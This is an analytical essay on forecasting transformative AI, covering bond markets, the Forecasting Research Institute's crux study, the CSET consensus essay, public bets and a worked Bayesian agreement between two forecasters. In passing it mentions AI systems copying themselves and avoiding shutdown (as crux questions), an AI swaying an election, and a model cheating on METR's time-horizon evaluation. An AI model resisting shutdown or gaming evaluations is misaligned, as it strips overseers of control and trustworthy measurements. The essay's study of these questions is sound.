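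Sceptics needn't count all of the rise in interest rates as evidence, because rates can rise for other reasons. The US government is borrowing about 6 percent of GDP this year, and central banks have stopped buying bonds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in the whole of 2025. They are borrowing because of AI, but this reflects their own optimism, which was already known, rather than investors' belief that economic growth will surge. However, a JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thinks investors may expect a productivity boom.

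Market reactions to AI news give conflicting evidence. In October, long-term rates fell during a scare about AI, despite high inflation figures. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, blamed worries about growth, which is what Chow and colleagues would predict. In November, AI shares fell sharply but rates hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as evidence that government deficits are the real cause of high rates.

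*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), the most systematic study, examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell around the releases, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI. In the simplest model, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or think extinction and extreme abundance less likely.

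Both readings seem odd, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss others. One comes from Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If AI enriches the owners of risky assets but leaves buyers of safe bonds worse off, the bond buyers will want to save more. In Maresca's model, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Chow and colleagues had already addressed the point about inequality, arguing that rich investors matter most in setting prices and that 30 percent growth would almost certainly benefit nearly everyone. Their reply is less convincing for growth of 11 percent, which would still be transformative.

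Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues estimate that if interest rates ought to be three percentage points higher, traders could make at least $1 trillion from US government bonds alone, and traders don't usually pass up that much profit. But a trader who is right might have to wait a decade for the money, which would be worth little after either extinction or universal abundance.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Stocks were at record highs in August, but a company can make enormous profits from AI without starting a new industrial revolution. If investors expected one, higher interest rates would make distant profits less valuable today. A payment of $100 in twenty years is worth $55 now at a real rate of 3 percent, but only $21 at 8 percent. The possibility of extinction would also lower share prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written almost entirely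 by AI agents, adds that people might buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI, in which case high prices would partly reflect fear of that loss.

Interest rates are therefore the better market forecast, and they are still evidence against very short timelines. Halperin said in March that markets were ruling out 30 percent growth soon, but that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in market prices. Because it is disputed whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower rates, a forecaster shouldn't give them much weight in a forecast for 2041. If the onlooker gives the market's estimate of roughly 20 percent a tenth of the weight, her probability falls from 51 to 48 percent.

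## Can sceptics and optimists agree on the signs in advance?

People can usually fit a new benchmark score, research finding or revenue figure to the view they already hold. That is much harder if they wrote down beforehand what each result would mean. Sceptics and optimists have tried to do this together in a research project, a joint essay and a series of bets. They have found many signs that matter to one side, but few that would bring the two sides much closer.

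### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposed views on AI to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters from the institute's 2022 tournament, and eleven were researchers who worried about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked them about risk rather than dates. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

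The median worried participant began at 25 percent and the median sceptic at 0.1 percent. Eight weeks later the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's best arguments, so lack of effort or misunderstanding can't explain the remaining gap. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

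The participants also looked for cruxes, here events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the best ones by calculating how far each person should expect to change their mind on learning whether the event had happened.

Their example is a forecaster called Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030. If it does, she will go up to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 15.7 percent. (The weighted average is still 20, because updates must balance.) The score for a move from probability *p* to probability *q* is

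*q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Because the score uses logarithms, a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for more than one from 15 to 15.1 percent. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's possible rise scores 0.0080 and her possible fall 0.0027. Weighting these by 35 and 65 percent gives the question a score of 0.0045. A perfect forecast of whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so the question is worth about 2 percent as much to her.

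Few questions did better than that for a typical participant. The table shows some of the best for each group.

| Group | Event by 2030 | Share of a crystal ball's value |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% |
| Worried | Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% |
| Worried | METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% |
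| Sceptics | The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk at 5 percent or more | 1.15% |
| Sceptics | Top superforecasters give at least a 90 percent chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% |
| Sceptics | An AI decides on its own to influence a democratic election, and heavily affects the result | 0.03% |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their own estimate at all if the safety researchers had halved theirs. These questions are therefore more useful for finding out whom each group trusts than for settling the argument.

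The METR question was the best at bringing the groups together, but it wouldn't have brought them far. Take the typical pair in the study, a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a worried participant at 22.9. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the sceptic would hardly move, the worried participant would go up to 30.5 percent, and the gap would *widen* to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them by the end of 2030, the worried participant would go down to 19.4 percent and the gap would narrow to about 19. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each result, the expected gap is 21.7 points instead of 22.7. (On their logarithmic scale, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that about 5 percent of the disagreement would disappear.)

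Economic growth and most AI capabilities did worse. The median member of each group wouldn't have changed their estimate on learning whether US growth would average at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030. Many didn't think growth had much to do with the risk, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Ten participants said that a year of global growth above 15 percent would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no difference. Such growth could be a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it.

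Participants forecast whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance and the median worried participant 10 percent, so the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 favours the sceptics' forecast by two to one. But neither group had expected such a result to change its view of the risk much.

The same signs might be more useful in an argument about dates. Both groups expected AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work to arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among sceptics and 88 percent among worried participants. News that AI was improving was therefore weak evidence in their dispute, which was over whether such AI would destroy humanity. They disagreed far more about how soon AI would transform the world. The worried group's median chance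 of a year of 15 percent growth by 2070 was 43 percent, against the sceptics' 2 percent, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every worried participant. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The project also found a reason to distrust such promises. After about ten minutes on a question about AI causing two large disasters, the second worse than the first, the median worried participant said such disasters would raise the risk to 37 percent. When these participants returned to the question for an hour, their median answer was 17 percent, which was below their starting estimate. People should therefore spend more than ten minutes on an agreement about future updates before signing it. Worried participants also often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several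 then lowered them because politicians were paying attention.

### Two camps that expected the same few years

In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted the workshop that led to the Asterisk essay. It brought together Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* camp, Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. After two days without finding a strong disagreement about the near future, they decided to write down what they agreed on, and Carlini drafted the essay.

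About half of its eleven points are mainly about policy. For example, both camps want outside audits of AI companies, and both think it would be dangerous for AI to rapidly improve itself in secret. The rest are largely predictions, and events have already begun to test several of them.

| Both camps expected | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI speeds up AI research, but not dramatically | In doubt, since METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before |
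| Before strong AGI, AI can't work alone for long periods | Looks wrong, since OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 88 hours |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Open, though agents were still brittle at using a screen in 2026 |
| In early 2029 AI still can't discover new science independently | Already looks wrong in mathematics |
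| In early 2029 people still do most jobs | On course |
| Strong AGI probably doesn't arrive before 2029 | Open |
| AI matters at least as much as the internet | Too early to measure |

Both camps underestimated what AI would do in mathematics. By July 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered AI's solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, the discussion had shifted to what would be left for mathematicians to do.

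When both sides make the same wrong prediction, the outcome may still surprise one side more than the other. When the essay came out, the *AI 2027* camp's medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so its members agreed "only barely" that it wouldn't arrive before 2029. Suppose they gave a 35 percent chance that it would, while Narayanan and Kapoor gave 3 percent. Both camps could agree that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, but if it did, the evidence would favour the *AI 2027* camp by almost twelve to one. The camps may have found so little disagreement partly because they compared their predictions without comparing how confident they were in them.

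Sceptics and optimists couldn't find a near-term test in 2025, but they now have more to disagree about and will have one by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be very close to strong AGI, and the date is at least a year earlier than the essay's prediction. If Narayanan and Kapoor would put the chance at 5 percent, the arrival of such AI by then would favour a forecaster who said 50 percent over them by ten to one, and its failure to arrive would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by 1.9 to one.

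One reader of the essay suggested a more precise question, which was whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60 to 70 percent of AI research by 2027 but people still supplied the original ideas. Anthropic in late 2026 looked rather like this, but the essay doesn't answer the question. The two camps did promise to keep working on measurements that would show which future was coming. CRUX, a testing project that involves Kapoor and Narayanan, is probably the closest to such a measurement so far.

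### Bets

A bet forces two people to agree on wording, a deadline and someone to settle it. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the best-known current one, which Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can't do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can.

Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two require an expert's skill: writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The last four are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A panel that both men accept will decide. It may count a task as possible even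 if nobody has built the system, provided that building it would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

We can infer a lot about Brundage's view from the odds, but very little about Marcus's. Brundage makes money on average only if AI's chance of succeeding is above about 91 percent (20,000 divided by 22,000). Marcus makes money on average at any lower probability, so he could have taken the bet while thinking that AI would probably succeed. In January 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

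The bet has a year left. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved by September at "approximately zero", but he is one of the bettors and the panel hasn't ruled. Metaculus forecasters have given AI a 90 percent chance of completing the proof-translation task before 2030, but the bet ends two years earlier.

Marcus's victory would still be weak evidence that AGI is far away. For Brundage to win, AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, so it has to manage at least one of the prizewinning book, screenplay and discovery, which hardly any people can do. Brundage would therefore lose even if AI matched a typical worker at everything.

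In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet $750 against Tamay Besiroglu's $250 that AI wouldn't be able to write a top-quality number theory paper on its own by 2030. He gave up the bet before he had to. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the standard was papers published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025, the AI could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would judge.

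By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results, though no AI had yet met the condition. He told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, that he had expected slower progress. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now calls "definitely not true". AI does only a small part of what mathematicians do, and makes up for missing skills with superhuman ones. So Litt misjudged both when the sign would appear and how much it would mean.

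Besiroglu had lost such a bet himself. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Barnett bet in 2022 against rapid progress before 2026. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years early. By then Barnett had taken the optimistic side against the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them within months. Barnett and Besiroglu both bet on faster progress after losing as sceptics, which is some evidence that public bets help people change their minds.

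Who wins a bet on AI progress can depend on small differences in wording. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at a mathematical olympiad between 2022 and 2025. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky also stated in advance how the result would change their views. In 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems, but it didn't solve the hardest one. A forecaster could easily have treated "wins gold" and "solves the hardest problem" as the same sign.

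Revenue is easier to measure, but it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI progress. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people who doubt the *AI 2027* scenario bet on the revenue of three AI-related companies up to the end of 2026. One threshold was quarterly revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia's data centre business. The bettor who didn't expect a crash still gave himself a 4 percent chance of losing, mostly because fraud or an internal crisis might sink one of the companies without a general crash. Given how AI revenue has grown, he looks almost certain to win.

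Sceptics sometimes offer bets that optimists don't accept. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to bet on his AGI forecasts. Marcus offered $1 million in 2024, when Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In August 2026 Musk made a similar prediction for the end of 2027, and Marcus says Musk didn't answer his million-dollar offer that time either. Musk's silence is poor evidence of what he believes, since a billionaire has little to gain from winning a million dollars.

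### Why not bet on transformative AI itself?

Money may be worth little to the winner. Imagine an optimist who gives transformative AI a 60 percent chance by 2041, and a sceptic who gives it 10 percent. If a dollar were worth the same either way, the optimist would gladly bet at even odds. But suppose she thinks AI will make everyone so rich that a dollar will be worth only a tenth as much to her. For each dollar she stakes, she then needs to win at least $6.67, because

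0.6 × 0.1 × $6.67 = 0.4 × $1.

Suppose an optimist gives transformative AI a 60 percent chance of arriving by a given year, and a sceptic gives it 10 percent. If she expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much after it arrives, she needs to win at least $6.67 for each dollar she stakes. Someone who saw only those odds would conclude that she gave transformative AI a 13 percent chance. If she expected a dollar to be worth a twentieth as much, she would need $13.33. The sceptic, if he expects money to keep its value, will offer at most $9, so the two couldn't bet despite being 50 points apart. He could offer more if he agreed with her about money, but the odds would then reflect their views on money as well as on AI. If she expects AI to kill everyone, no prize is large enough to make her bet.

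The sceptic can get round this by paying first. Suppose he gives her $100 now, and she repays a larger sum in 2041 if transformative AI hasn't arrived. At 5 percent interest a year, his $100 would otherwise grow to $208 by then. He thinks he has a 90 percent chance of being repaid, so he needs at least $231. She thinks she has a 40 percent chance of having to repay him, so she can promise up to $520. Any sum in between suits both, as long as he trusts her to pay fifteen years later.

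Sceptics and optimists would still have to agree on what had happened. A bet on "AI as important as the industrial revolution" needs a judge who can recognise a change of that size while it is still under way. Ben Moll's bet on economic growth solves that problem by using official statistics, but the statistics will lag behind the change.

Bets on earlier signs can be worded more concretely and pay out within a few years, while money still matters. But they test only part of each bettor's view. Litt could lose his bet and still doubt that AI would soon do the rest of a mathematician's job, let alone other people's jobs.

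### Where the wording breaks down

People can read the same question and imagine different events. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example "Will an AI resist being shut down?" A worried person may picture an AI defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a minor lab result that barely meets the definition. They will then seem to disagree about what a "yes" would mean, though they might react identically if they pictured the same event. One participant complained that his answers to another question were "so extremely sensitive to what counts/who's judging" that they were almost meaningless.

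The source used to settle a bet can also fail. For example, the result of a bet on METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how the bettors treated cheating by the model. Good resolution criteria specify the exact measurement, what happens if nobody publishes it, and how to handle the obvious ways of passing the test without having the skill.

Both sides can agree to change the criteria early, as long as neither knows the result. Marcus and Brundage narrowed their proof-translation task after Litt raised concerns. The AI now has to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers that rely only on mathematics already available in computer-checkable form, or nearly so. The judge should have no stake in the result. Litt judged his own bet and was generous to his opponent, but few people would want to rely on an opponent's generosity in a bet with higher stakes.

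### An agreement between two forecasters

Ines is a sceptic who gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance by the end of 2041, if nobody deliberately slows development. Omar is an optimist who gives it 60 percent. Both are almost sure it won't arrive before 2030, so three more years without it would hardly change their estimates. They choose three signs that address different doubts: whether AI can do messy work, whether it is speeding up its own development, and whether people will pay for it on a transformative scale.

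| Sign | What counts as a yes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Messy work | Ines picks ten projects that firms have already paid people to finish, each of which took a skilled person at least three weeks. One AI agent completes seven or more, without help, to the client's satisfaction | 31 December 2027 |
| Faster research | Outside evaluators with access to internal data find that two companies each improved their models at least three times as fast over a year as in 2024, with a 95 percent interval wholly above 2 | 31 December 2028 |
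| Paid use | OpenAI and Anthropic together report more than $1 trillion in revenue for 2029, not counting sales to each other or to their suppliers | 30 June 2030 |

The second sign resembles the threshold Anthropic set for itself, but it fixes the baseline year and requires two companies, so one unusual company can't decide the result.

The sceptic and the optimist appoint a judge they both trust, who has no money on the outcome. She rules within thirty days of each deadline and may consult anyone, but she can't change the criteria. If the evaluators never get access to the data, or a deliberate slowdown begins, she declares the affected question void and neither of them changes their probability because of it.

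Next they agree on how likely each sign is if transformative AI is coming by 2041, and how likely the sign is otherwise. In either case, seeing one sign makes the next more likely, so the probabilities for later signs depend on which earlier ones appeared.

| Sign | Earlier results | If it is coming | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy work | | 50% | 20% |
| Faster research | Yes | 70% | 40% |
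| Faster research | No | 30% | 10% |
| Paid use | Two yes | 70% | 30% |
| Paid use | One yes | 50% | 15% |
| Paid use | None | 25% | 5% |

They then apply Bayes's rule. The probability of three yeses is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24.5 percent, if transformative AI is coming, and 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 2.4 percent, if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10.2, so Ines's odds rise from 1:9 to slightly better than even. They do the same calculation for every combination of answers and sign the result.

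| Messy work | Faster research | Paid use | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 53% | 94% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17% | 74% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 32% | 86% |
| Yes | No | No | 8% | 52% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 41% | 90% |
| No | Yes | No | 11% | 62% |
| No | No | Yes | 21% | 78% |
| No | No | No | 4% | 37% |

They also record the probability each will assign after the first deadline. If the agent succeeds at messy work, Ines will move to 22 percent and Omar to 79 percent. If it fails, Ines will move to 6 percent and Omar to 48 percent.

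Some rows of the table are easy to get wrong by instinct. If AI masters messy work but the other two signs don't appear, both forecasters should end up with a lower probability than they started with. Without the table, Omar would probably remember the success and Ines the two failures.

Ines and Omar can also back their agreement with a bet. Ines's figures imply a 23 percent chance of the first sign, and Omar's imply 38 percent. Suppose Omar pays Ines $30 if the sign doesn't appear, and Ines pays Omar $70 if it does. By their own estimates, Ines expects to gain about $7 and Omar about $8. They differ by only 15 points on messy work, compared with 50 on transformative AI, but they can settle this bet in just over a year, while the money will still be worth having.

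Suppose the agent completes eight of the ten projects in 2027, but Ines says they were too easy and stays at 10 percent. Omar can point out that she chose them and promised to raise her probability to 22 percent. Or suppose that none of the three signs has appeared by the middle of 2030, and Omar says that transformative AI is running late and his probability is still 60 percent. He had promised to drop to 37 percent, and to get back to 60 he needs other evidence that is 2.6 times as likely if transformative AI is coming as if it isn't. If he has such evidence, perhaps from a breakthrough in 2029 that neither of them foresaw, he can name it and Ines can judge whether it is worth a factor of 2.6. If he can't name any, he has changed his standard after seeing the result.

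Ines faces the same test if all three signs appear and she goes no higher than 15 percent. She would need evidence *against* transformative AI with a likelihood ratio of more than six to one. She couldn't dismiss revenue by saying she had always thought it irrelevant, because she signed a table that counted it as evidence.

Agreeing on the signs won't bring the sceptic and the optimist to the same view of transformative AI. They will be just over 40 percentage points apart if every sign appears and just over 30 if none does, and both expect the gap to be about 40 points on average. They started with very different priors and accepted the same likelihood ratios, so the ratio between their odds never changes. To close the rest of the gap, they would have to argue about the priors or wait for stronger evidence.

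Real forecasters may not accept the same ratios either. A sceptic who expects hospitals and governments to take decades to adapt might give the research sign a ratio close to 1. Each person can then write a separate table, as long as it balances. Some results may push the two forecasters further apart, as the METR question could have done in 2023, but they will know that in advance.
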